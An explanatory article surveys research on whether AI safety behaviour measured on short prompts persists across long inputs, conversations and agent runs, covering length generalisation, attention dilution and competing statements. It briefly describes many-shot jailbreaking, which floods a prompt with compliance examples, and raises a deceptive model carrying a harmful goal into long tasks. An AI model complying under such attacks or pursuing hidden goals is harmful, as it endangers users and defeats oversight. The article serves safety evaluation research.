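# Do safety-relevant behaviours tested on small inputs persist on much larger ones?

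## What does it mean to test a model small and use it large?

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to follow some instructions and refuse others. Safety testing measures how reliably such a model behaves where a failure could hurt someone. A tester might count how often the model gives instructions for making a weapon or deletes files that the user told it to leave alone.

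In most of these tests, the tester sends the model a sentence or two and grades the answer. The same model is then used to work through case files of several hundred pages, keep up a conversation for weeks, or spend a night rewriting a company's software. Anyone who relies on the short test in those settings is inferring how the model behaves at sizes nobody tested, which is called size extrapolation. Engineers do something similar when they test a scale model of a bridge, but they know from theory which measurements carry over to the full-sized bridge and which do not. For example, they know that weight grows faster than strength. There is no comparably settled theory for language models, so researchers mostly have to find out by experiment what carries over.

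### Tokens, turns and runs

Models read and write in tokens, which are short strings of characters, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the basic unit of information for most AI models. The context is all the text a model can see when it produces its next token: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents, and the model's own earlier replies. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Within a conversation, information passes from one reply to the next only through the context, so the context grows as the conversation does, at least until the window is full.

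A turn is one party's contribution to a conversation, though some papers count a message and its reply together as one turn. Many recent models also write reasoning text, in which they work through a problem before answering, and which the user may never see. Reasoning text consists of tokens like any other text, and a hard question can lead a model to write a lot of it.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code and sending messages to other agents as examples of such actions. In each step, the agent picks an action, the software carries it out, and the result is added to the context. A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is everything from the instruction to the finish. There is no sharp line between agents and chatbots. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3%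 of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT used at least one external tool.

### The usual safety test

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, a tester sends each harmful request in a new conversation, with no earlier messages, and the model replies once. A grader, often a second model, labels each reply, and the tester reports the percentage that are refusals.

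Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, describe testing with a single harmful prompt as common practice, and the first turn of their own experiment works in just this way. The grader was Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the prompt, three openly available models gave safe first replies between 85% and 100% of the time. (A safe reply need not be a refusal. A model that answers a question about drug doses by sending the user to a pharmacist has also replied safely, so the two rates can differ a little.)

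A test this small is inexpensive to run, and other laboratories can repeat it. When the model fails, the tester knows that the request itself caused the failure, because the context held almost nothing else. But a short test also resembles most safety training, which, as Salmani and Lewis point out, uses short, single-prompt examples with feedback on isolated replies. A good score therefore shows that the model behaves well in roughly the conditions it was trained in, and is weaker evidence about conditions that neither the training nor the test included.

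### Several kinds of size

"Longer" can refer to several things, and the experiments on the subject do not all vary the same one.

| Axis of size | A small case | A large case |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | A one-sentence question | The same question after a 400-page contract |
| Conversation turns | One request and one reply | A conversation that the user resumes every evening for a month |
| Agent steps | One web search | Several hundred commands on a company's code |
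| Reasoning tokens | An answer with no working | An answer after many pages of working |
| Items or rules | One email to check against one rule | Five thousand emails and forty rules |

Input length, conversation length and the number of agent steps often grow together, but they don't have to. When a lawyer pastes in a 400-page contract and asks whether it contains a penalty clause, the input is very long, but the conversation is one question and one answer, with no agent steps. When a programmer types "find out why the login page is slow", the input is very short, but the agent may take two hundred steps. If each step returns only a line or two, the agent may finish with less text in its context than the lawyer's model had at the start.

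Even among agent tasks, size has several meanings. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities that researchers call "long horizon": the fewest actions needed, the number of milestones a tester can check separately, the depth of the chain in which each stage depends on the last, the duration of the run, and the amount of earlier history the model can see. The paper contrasts a hundred independent renames in a codebase with a migration that changes the database's structure, then its storage, the programming interface and finally the client software. The renames are more work but don't depend on one another, whereas the migration has few stages and a mistake in the first can spoil all the rest. The number of actions indicates neither the amount of work nor the depth of dependence, since one command can change hundreds of files and a single obscure bug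 can take many turns.

Peng and colleagues propose that testers report two numbers for each task. Work exposure is the number of required stages that a tester can verify separately, and dependency depth is the number of stages on the longest required chain. If each rename counts as a stage, the first job has a work exposure of 100 and a dependency depth of 1. The migration, with one stage for each layer, scores 4 on both. Both numbers depend partly on how the tester divides the task into stages.

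METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a long task differently. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A search for needles in a haystack of ten million words isn't a long task either, because many people or many parallel calls to a model could share the work. This rule is sensible for measuring ability but fits safety less well. If someone puts a large pile of documents into one context, the input is still large even though the documents could have been divided, and a dangerous passage near the middle has a lot of other text around it.

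Here, "small" and "large" describe the input, conversation or job given to a fixed model. The "large" in "large language model" refers instead to the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Salmani and Lewis, for example, varied the size of the model, running models with about 3, 20 and 26 billion parameters through conversations of the same length. A separate literature examines whether bigger models are safer.

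### Three things that "persist" can mean

Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in a short test and model B refuses 90. A tester then hides the same requests in long documents.

In the simplest sense, the behaviour persists if the rate stays the same, so A still refuses about 98 and B about 90. A developer needs this kind of persistence to predict how many harmful answers will reach the public. For agents, the rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per run, because a constant risk per step makes longer runs riskier.

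In a weaker sense, a behaviour persists if the models keep the same ranking. If A drops to 70 and B to 55, both have become much less safe, but a company that chose A from the short test would still have chosen the safer model. The preserved ranking would not help a regulator who has to enforce a fixed standard. Rankings can also change while the rates barely move. If the short scores had been 98 and 97, a two-point shift on long inputs could reverse the order.

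In the third sense, a behaviour persists if the same internal rule produces it at both sizes. Model A might refuse because it infers what the user wants and classifies it as harmful, or because certain alarming words appear near the end of the context, as they nearly always do in a short prompt. Either rule could produce a score of 98 on the short test, but only the first would be likely to keep producing refusals on long documents, where the alarming words may be fifty pages back.

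The third sense does not guarantee the first, because a model can apply the same rule at every size and still perform worse on larger inputs. Suppose a filter flags any text in which more than one sentence in twenty is harmful. It flags a message of 20 sentences with two harmful ones, but passes a document of 200 sentences that contains the same two, because the share of harmful sentences has fallen from 10% to 1%. A steady success rate does not prove that the rule is steady either, since a bad rule can give good answers up to 10,000 tokens and fail at 100,000. Knowing the rule would help testers predict behaviour at sizes nobody has tried, but it is much the hardest of the three to establish, because they have to look inside the model or devise inputs on which the candidate rules give different results.

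### How far apart tests and use are

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A harmful request of forty words is perhaps fifty tokens long, so the window could hold about twenty thousand such requests. The window is an upper limit, and most inputs are far shorter.

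Salmani and Lewis report that existing multi-turn benchmarks commonly run for three to ten turns, generally using dialogues written in advance. Their own experiment ran for 101 messages after the opening prompt, 51 of them from the model under test. Some people talk to chatbots for far longer. Salmani and Lewis cite two cases of suicide after long use of a companion chatbot, one after about six weeks of conversation and the other after an attachment that reportedly lasted months. These accounts come from a lawsuit and the press, and do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

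Agent runs are easier to measure, and most are short. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. These figures suggest that short tests resemble most turns in length. However, every million turns still include a thousand of the longest ones, and many short turns in one session can build up a long context.

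A count of users or turns also understates how much work the long jobs account for. Using figures from mid-2026, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but that it produced 16.5% of the output tokens for all active individual users. Among organisational users, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That requires running several agents at once, so the figure measures the total volume of work rather than the length of any one run.

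The longest jobs have become longer since Anthropic's study. Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, the product page for a model released in June 2026, advertises work "for days at a time". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a 30-hour job in which the newer models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. That job lasted 2,400 times as long as the median turn in Claude Code. It is a showpiece, and work on that scale may well consist of many shorter runs side by side, but safety claims about these models now have to cover jobs up to that length.

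Another common measure is the time a person would take to do a task, which is easy to confuse with the agent's running time. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, alongside its own 99.9th-percentile running time of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not comparable, because METR's figure describes the difficulty of a task in an idealised setting, while its own describes what happened when real users could step in.

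Measured by how long the work would take a person, the tasks users request have grown quickly. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. These estimates are rough because a language model made them from transcripts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

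Even ability tests designed to measure long tasks have had trouble keeping up with models. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A safety test that ends after one reply, or even ten, leaves a much wider gap between the length of the test and the length of use.

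People also watch large jobs less closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic attributes the lower involvement on complex tasks partly to the difficulty of approving each step as the number of steps grows.

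## Why can two rules agree on every short input and differ on long ones?

Suppose a company's filter for harmful text might follow one of two rules. Rule A flags a text if any of its sentences is harmful. Rule B flags a text if at least 10% of its sentences are harmful. The rules agree on every text of up to ten sentences. If no sentence is harmful, neither rule flags the text. If any sentence is harmful, then at least 10% of the sentences are, so both rules flag the text.

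| Sentences | Harmful sentences | Harmful share | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | flags | flags |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | flags | flags |
| 11 | 1 | 9.1% | flags | passes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | flags | passes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | flags | flags |

The two rules give the same answer on every text of ten sentences or fewer, so a tester who uses only texts that short cannot find out which rule the filter follows, no matter how many they try.

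Testing on longer texts doesn't remove the problem, because for any maximum length N, some rule agrees with rule A up to N sentences and can differ from it at N + 1. One such rule flags a text when at least 1/N of its sentences are harmful. Other rules fit the short texts equally well but fail differently on long ones. "Flag if any of the last ten sentences is harmful" misses harmful sentences that come earlier. "Flag if any sentence is harmful or the text has more than ten sentences" flags every longer text, including harmless ones. The short tests therefore don't establish even whether the filter will be too lax or too strict on long texts.

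If a programmer had written the filter by hand, the company could read the rule in the code. A language model learns its rules from examples, and short examples fit A and B equally well.

### What decides between the rules

In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats this as a general problem about learning. AISI says that training data fix a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain, and that infinitely many functions match those data but differ on other inputs. Which function the model learns depends on its inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some rules over others. These come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, the order of the examples and even the way the software splits text into tokens.

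Small networks trained on the same small inputs can behave differently on larger ones, depending on their architecture and, to some extent, on chance. For one task in *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained several kinds of network on mazes of size 11 and tested them on mazes of size 61. Their own network, which repeats one local step as often as the maze requires, solved 99.97% of the large mazes. An earlier network that also repeats its steps averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random seed. A network with a fixed number of layers solved none.

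### Defining length generalisation

Let f be the rule the developer intends and T the trained model. Suppose T(x) = f(x) for every input x of length N or less, where N is the length of the longest training input. The model length-generalises if T(x) = f(x) for every longer input too. Experimenters usually test a weaker condition, such as high accuracy at two or five times the training length.

Handling longer inputs is different from handling new inputs of a familiar length, and more data or a bigger model does not necessarily make it possible. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment on addition by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters that were trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did produce models that could add 60-digit numbers.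 Past a certain point, extra examples made little difference.

### Tasks with short programs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers each use an operation called attention to combine information from earlier positions in the text. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one set of weights can define a procedure for inputs of any length. It is still unclear when training produces a procedure that stays correct as inputs get longer.

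Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed an answer based on RASP-L, a small programming language that mimics a transformer. It has no loops or branches, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably length-generalise on an algorithmic task under three conditions:

- a single transformer can perform the task at all lengths;
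- the procedure is simple enough to write in RASP-L;
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions, and a transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at length 100. Addition in its usual format does not meet them, but when Zhou and colleagues rewrote the format so that a short program existed, transformers began to generalise on addition too. The researchers present the conjecture as a predictive tool for algorithmic tasks. They do not claim that the network literally contains the program, and they expect accuracy to fall somewhat at great lengths.

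Rule B shows why the third condition matters. If each sentence is a single symbol already labelled "harmful" or "harmless", one attention step in RASP can compute the share of sentences that are harmful, because attention averages the values it selects. Rule A then checks whether that share is above zero, and rule B checks whether it is at least 0.1. The two programs are about equally short, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to expect A. To distinguish the rules, the training data would have to include texts of more than ten sentences.

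Even if a short program exists, training may be unlikely to find it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations chaotically, at least until training finds one worth strengthening.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the conjecture for an idealised learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that reproduce the intended rule on every input up to length n/2, and picks one whose complexity penalty is close to the minimum. If a single idealised transformer can express the rule at all lengths, using position only in certain restricted ways, then for large enough n every transformer the learner picks is correct up to length n. This holds because the penalty leaves only finitely many underlying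 algorithms to choose from, and longer inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones. In the filter example, the learner could not separate rule A from rule B until n reached 22, when it would first see texts of eleven sentences.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit on all shorter inputs and a penalty that ordinary training does not use, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation methods have a similar effect. It also gives no value for "large enough". *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that guarantees of this kind describe where a sequence of transformers ends up as the training inputs grow without limit.

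Even so, the theory has predicted results on toy problems well. Researchers now usually state it in terms of C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports experiments where ordinary training produced length generalisation on the algorithmic tasks that a version of C-RASP can express. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one its authors know of. But C-RASP can express both rule A and rule B, so the framework predicts that a transformer could generalise either rule to long texts, and it doesn't help determine which one a developer has taught with short texts.

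### How long must the training inputs be?

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for a transformer to generalise to longer ones. They proved that transformers with one or two layers generalise in this way when their internal behaviour on short inputs can simulate their behaviour on longer ones. More complex tasks therefore need richer training data.

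Yang and colleagues asked whether a general bound exists, using a quantity called length complexity. Each pair of different rules has a shortest input that separates them. Length complexity is the length of the longest such input among all pairs of rules whose descriptions fit within a given size. For rules A and B, the shortest separating text has eleven sentences. Changing rule B's threshold from one in ten to one in a million adds a few digits to its description, but the shortest separating text then has 1,000,001 sentences. The necessary length can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the description.

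Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP programs, or for a class of transformers equivalent to them, even when they have only two layers. If such an algorithm existed, one could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by trying every input up to the computed length. But for any polynomial equation, one can build a C-RASP program that accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Checking whether that program is equivalent to one that accepts nothing would then settle whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

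Yang and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. For these, a sufficient length exists and can be computed, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the network. Both results assume a learner that sees every possible input up to the limit and fits them all perfectly. Ordinary training provides less information, which strengthens the negative result. In experiments, transformers have extrapolated only partially, from length 50 to 150 or from 40 to 500, before their performance declined.

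In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) proved that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on every string up to a certain length C agree on all strings. As such a transformer processes a string, it adds to its stored information and never removes any. A machine that compares two of them therefore passes through a finite chain of states and never returns to one it has left. If the two transformers disagree on any string, they disagree on one no longer than this chain, and the chain's length is at most C.

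If the training strings are shorter than C, the theory guarantees nothing about longer strings, however many examples there are. At exactly C, there is a guarantee, but it requires an enormous number of random strings because very few reach the end of the chain. With an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10, only one string in 1,024 is certain to get there. Doubling the length to 20 cuts the required number of strings by a factor of at least 512. Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three families of toy tasks, tested them at five times the training length, and also found that longer training strings could replace a much larger number of short ones.

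The theorem does not account for the positional information that most language models receive, and its constants are too large to give realistic numbers for any actual model. Fixed-precision transformers cannot compare two counts that grow without limit, so none can follow rule B at every length. Such a transformer could still match rule B on texts up to some great length, and a developer would need to know C to rule that out.

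### Closure size

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a November 2026 preprint dated 2027, He and Wu define a learner's situation as everything its next action depends on. A situation may include a coordinate, which is a quantity, such as a position or a count, that keeps taking new values as the input grows. Or it may include only coincidences, such as whether two symbols match, which have the same few possible values at every input size.

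Any learner that reads a coordinate while answering provably has a "twin" that gives the same answers on every training input but a different answer on some longer one. The twin's answers differ from the learner's only where the coordinate takes a value that never occurred in training. The philosopher Saul Kripke's *quus* is a rule of this kind. It matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

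A learner that reads only coincidences and has finitely many internal states can be in only finitely many situations. A procedure's closure size is the input size by which every situation that will ever arise in it has already arisen. The closure size is 2 for reversing a string and 9 for binary addition. If a learner acts exactly as the correct procedure does on all inputs up to the closure size, it will do so on every input its memory can hold.

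By this definition, rule A has a closure size of 2. To apply it, a filter that reads one sentence at a time needs to track only whether any earlier sentence was harmful and whether the current one is. All four combinations occur in texts of one or two sentences. Rule B depends on counts, which are coordinates. Tests on short texts can therefore establish that a filter follows rule A only if something else guarantees that the filter isn't counting.

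He and Wu built that guarantee into their networks, whose memory is made of cycles. The decision-making part of each network has no access to the cycles' positions. He and Wu trained the networks on strings of at most five symbols, then substituted larger cycles, and the networks reversed a string of a million symbols without error. The 21 runs that trained on strings shorter than the task's closure size all fitted their training data, but none extrapolated. Nineteen ordinary transformer runs fitted training strings of up to 40 symbols, and none of those extrapolated either.

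A learner that answers correctly up to the closure size can still fail on longer inputs unless it uses its memory as the correct procedure does. If it has spare internal states, it can fit the short inputs in some other way. Networks trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols, just above the closure size, learned a quus-like rule that failed on longer sums. When the training sums had up to twenty symbols, this failure nearly disappeared. He and Wu prove that the experience needed to exclude such rules grows with the number of spare states. A large language model has many spare states, and a safety tester normally sees only its answers.

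One of their experiments detected the problem using only short inputs. They gave some networks a step counter, then ran short inputs with the counter set to the values it would have on long ones. On a modular arithmetic task, this changed between 33% and 55% of the answers, and the same networks' accuracy fell to between 29% and 67% on long inputs. Networks that had learned to ignore the counter changed almost no answers and remained perfectly accurate at length 500. This test would be harder to run on a commercial language model. A tester without access to the model's internals can move a request to a later position only by putting other text before it, and that text may itself change the answer.

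### Why the theorems do not cover refusal

All these results concern tasks with an exact definition, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. Nobody has written a program that decides whether a request is harmful, so nobody can check whether such a program is short or compute its length complexity or closure size. The filter example avoids this problem only by assuming that each sentence is already correctly labelled.

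The theorems also assume a perfect or nearly perfect fit on short inputs. Refusal doesn't meet that condition, because Salmani and Lewis got some unsafe replies even when they tested single prompts. Several of the proofs consider a network that learns one task from scratch, whereas a language model learns to refuse after training on a vast amount of other text. Adding 20-digit numbers is the same operation as adding 15-digit ones, but the correct reply to a request may change as the conversation grows. A request for the lethal dose of a drug may deserve a different reply after fifty pages that show the user to be a toxicologist, or to be planning a murder.

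AISI's agenda lists many-shot jailbreaking among its examples of unexplained failures. In this attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests until the real model complies too. AISI calls most explanations of such failures "post-hoc stories", such as the suggestion that the model had learned a brittle shortcut, and asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted them. The bounds published in 2026 are quantitative, but they do not predict how many examples would make a given model comply.

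The agenda also suggests that a model with deceptive goals would probably need to generalise to greater lengths, so better length generalisation is not always good for safety. A model could carry a harmful goal into long tasks as reliably as a useful restriction. The agenda leaves open how likely models are to misbehave after long interactions.

### Does safety generalise less well than skill?

A model might extend its skills to new circumstances but not its caution. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this can happen because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. For example, a drone might fly to whatever point its owner selects. Moving the point by a metre hardly changes the direct route, but if the move puts a forbidden zone in the way, the safe route may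 have to go round the other side of the zone.

They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the greatest amount by which the correct behaviour can change per unit of change in the task. A larger constant generally makes a relationship harder to learn from examples. For a standard problem in control theory, they proved that the constant for safe control is at least a certain multiple of the constant for control that ignores safety. Depending on the system, this multiple can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below one, in which case the theorem does not show that safe control has the larger constant. The proof covers only resistance to disturbances in linear systems, under several technical conditions. In simulations, the constant for safe control was consistently larger, even where those conditions failed.

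Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. For a simulated quadcopter, the error on familiar destinations was below 1 with every teacher. On new destinations, it was about 25 with the unsafe teacher, 145 with a teacher that avoided forbidden zones and 194 with one that allowed for disturbances. The gap was smaller for a small language model that learned to handle customer records. Its error on familiar tasks was about 16 with either teacher, and on new tasks it rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher and 16.9 with the unsafe one.

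Slutzky and colleagues tested agents on new tasks and did not compare short runs with long ones, so their findings are not evidence that caution fades as a familiar task gets larger. The findings could still matter for long runs, because an agent that works for hours has more chances to encounter a subtask that its safety training never covered.

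## How can added text change what a fixed model does?

A trained model's weights stay the same whether the context holds fifty tokens or a million, but extra text can still change the answer in at least three ways. The relevant words may receive a smaller share of the model's attention, they may be too far from the point where the model must use them, or the added text may serve as evidence about what kind of reply should come next.

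### How attention divides its weight

A transformer contains many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for every token up to that position it computes two more lists, a key and a value. The head scores each token by multiplying the query by that token's key, and the score is high when the two match. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

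The weights always add up to 1, so every added token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one token matters, and its score is higher by Δ than the score of each of N other tokens. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + N)

This equals one half when e^Δ = N, so the token needs a lead of ln N to keep half the attention. A lead of 6.9 is enough when N is 1,000, but at N = 1,000,000 it leaves the token with about 0.1% of the weight, and the token would need a lead of 13.8 to keep half. Dilution is this shrinking of the relevant part's share as the rest grows.

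The necessary lead grows logarithmically with the length of the text, so doubling the text raises it by only 0.7. The extra 0.7 has to come from the scores the attention head computes, since softmax doesn't supply it, and the head learned to compute those scores on inputs of limited length.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution eventually affects every head that attends to the whole input. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two constants, m and M, and that the temperature θ, which divides every score before the exponentiation, is above zero. With n tokens, no weight can then exceed e^((M−m)/θ)/n, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their theorem shows that the scores stay within a fixed range, however long the input is, if the transformer draws its tokens from a finite vocabulary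 and all its layers are continuous functions.

How soon dilution matters depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. With that gap and a temperature of 1, no token can receive more than about 7% of the attention weight at 4,000 tokens, or 0.03% at a million. But the widest gap in the same model was 14.8, and for that head the bound doesn't fall below 100%, and so doesn't limit the weight, until the input passes 2.6 million tokens. The theorem guarantees that attention is eventually diluted, but not that a model's most focused heads lose their focus within a window of a million tokens.

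Dilution could turn rule A, the strict filter of the earlier example, into something like rule B. To carry out rule A, a head must let one harmful sentence dominate however many others there are. Suppose each sentence is a single token and the next layer raises the flag only when the harmful one holds at least 10% of the weight. With a lead of 6.9, the filter catches a lone harmful sentence among up to about 9,000 others but misses it beyond that, so tests that stopped at 5,000 sentences would not reveal the failure.

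Veličković and colleagues saw a gradual version of this in a small network with one attention head. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items to report the class of the highest-priority item. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%.

### Sharper attention and wrong scores

If flattened attention were the only cause, sharpening it would fully solve the problem. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested this by computing attention in already trained networks at zero temperature, so that only the top-scoring candidates count.

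Setting the softmax temperature to zero made networks much more accurate on large inputs in one task, based on the card game SET. Three cards form a set when each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The networks had to decide whether two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. After training on tables of 8 cards, they were right 72.0% of the time on tables of 364. With the same weights and a temperature of zero, they were right 99.8% of the time. The networks had learned scores that ranked the cards correctly, but softmax had given too much weight to lower-scoring cards.

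On the highest-priority task, zero temperature did not help enough. Softmax networks that had trained on sets of at most 16 items picked correctly from only 36.3% of sets of 4,096, even when read at zero temperature. Mohsenvand traced the errors to the scores. Each class of item carried a small fixed bonus or penalty, and these differed by between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the whole priority range. If 16 items spread evenly over the range, neighbours are about 60 thousandths apart, so the bias almost never changes the winner. Among 4,096 items, neighbours are about a quarter of a thousandth apart, and the bias often decides. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution and the blurring a failure of dispersion. (A third failure, carried error, affects networks that run the same layers repeatedly and pass a slightly wrong result from one round to the next.)

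Sharpening the attention repairs dispersion, but when the scores are wrong it makes the head put even more weight on the wrong token. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) found the same limit earlier, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Their transformers had to remember a single bit while ignoring everything after it, and they made rare, irregular mistakes. Training the attention to be sharper cut the mistakes about tenfold, but no method they tried removed them all.

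Several remedies for dispersion follow from the ln N formula. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) describes a method, Scalable-Softmax, that multiplies every score by s ln N, where s is a learned number. A lead of Δ then becomes sΔ ln N, and the relevant token's weight becomes N^(sΔ)/(N^(sΔ) + N), which is at least one half at every length if sΔ is at least 1. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, cites a proof that this kind of scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp.

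Other designs give some tokens no attention weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function under which a fixed number of high-scoring tokens keep a constant share of the weight at any length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines searches over document collections of up to a million tokens. It attributes failed searches to dispersion and tries scoring whole documents first, then attending only to a shortlist. This helps only if the shortlist includes the dangerous passage, so the resolution problem recurs when the documents are scored.

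These remedies work less well on a model that is already trained. Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature of their trained one-head network whenever its attention looked too flat, which raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. Gemma 2B benefited only after fine-tuning with the temperature-adjusted softmax, when it improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. Mohsenvand's redesigned layer, which compares priorities directly instead of through learned scores, was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. However, it keeps a separate record for every pair of items, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of items.

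### What the added text contains

The ln N formula assumes that all the other tokens score equally, but in real text their scores vary. Ten thousand tokens about gardening may score so low against a question about passwords that together they take almost no weight, while a single sentence about a different password may take half.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of added length separately from the effect of competing statements. Each context contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The rest was either padding, which adds only length, or other statements in the same format. When the padding was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When competing statements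 replaced the padding in the same positions, the model answered between 11% and 21% correctly.

Almost all the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Without such statements, five small models stayed at 97% accuracy or better in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, even though the filler had the same format as the evidence. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader would have to guess. Some of the loss therefore reflects an ambiguous question, which makes the result less surprising than the headline figures suggest. However, accuracy fell further than it would have if the models had guessed evenly between the codes.

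Liu also measured how much of the models' attention stayed on the evidence. Across 126,473 trials, this explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, loss stayed near zero until attention to the evidence had fallen to about half its usual level, then rose steeply. If restrictions behave like codes, a model may follow "never email customers" through three hundred pages of unrelated contracts but stop following it after a few paragraphs about emailing customers. A safety test padded only with neutral text would not detect this failure.

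### Distance from the instruction

A developer's instructions are usually at the start of the context, and the model acts at the end. As a conversation or an agent's run continues, the instructions get further from the point where the model acts, even if nothing in between competes for attention.

Most current models encode position so that an attention score depends partly on the distance between two tokens. Very long distances are rare in training, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list this among the reasons why models use much less of their context than they can hold. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) raises the related possibility that two positions that are far apart can contribute almost equally to a head's score, in which case the head can't use position to distinguish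 the relevant passage from a similar one.

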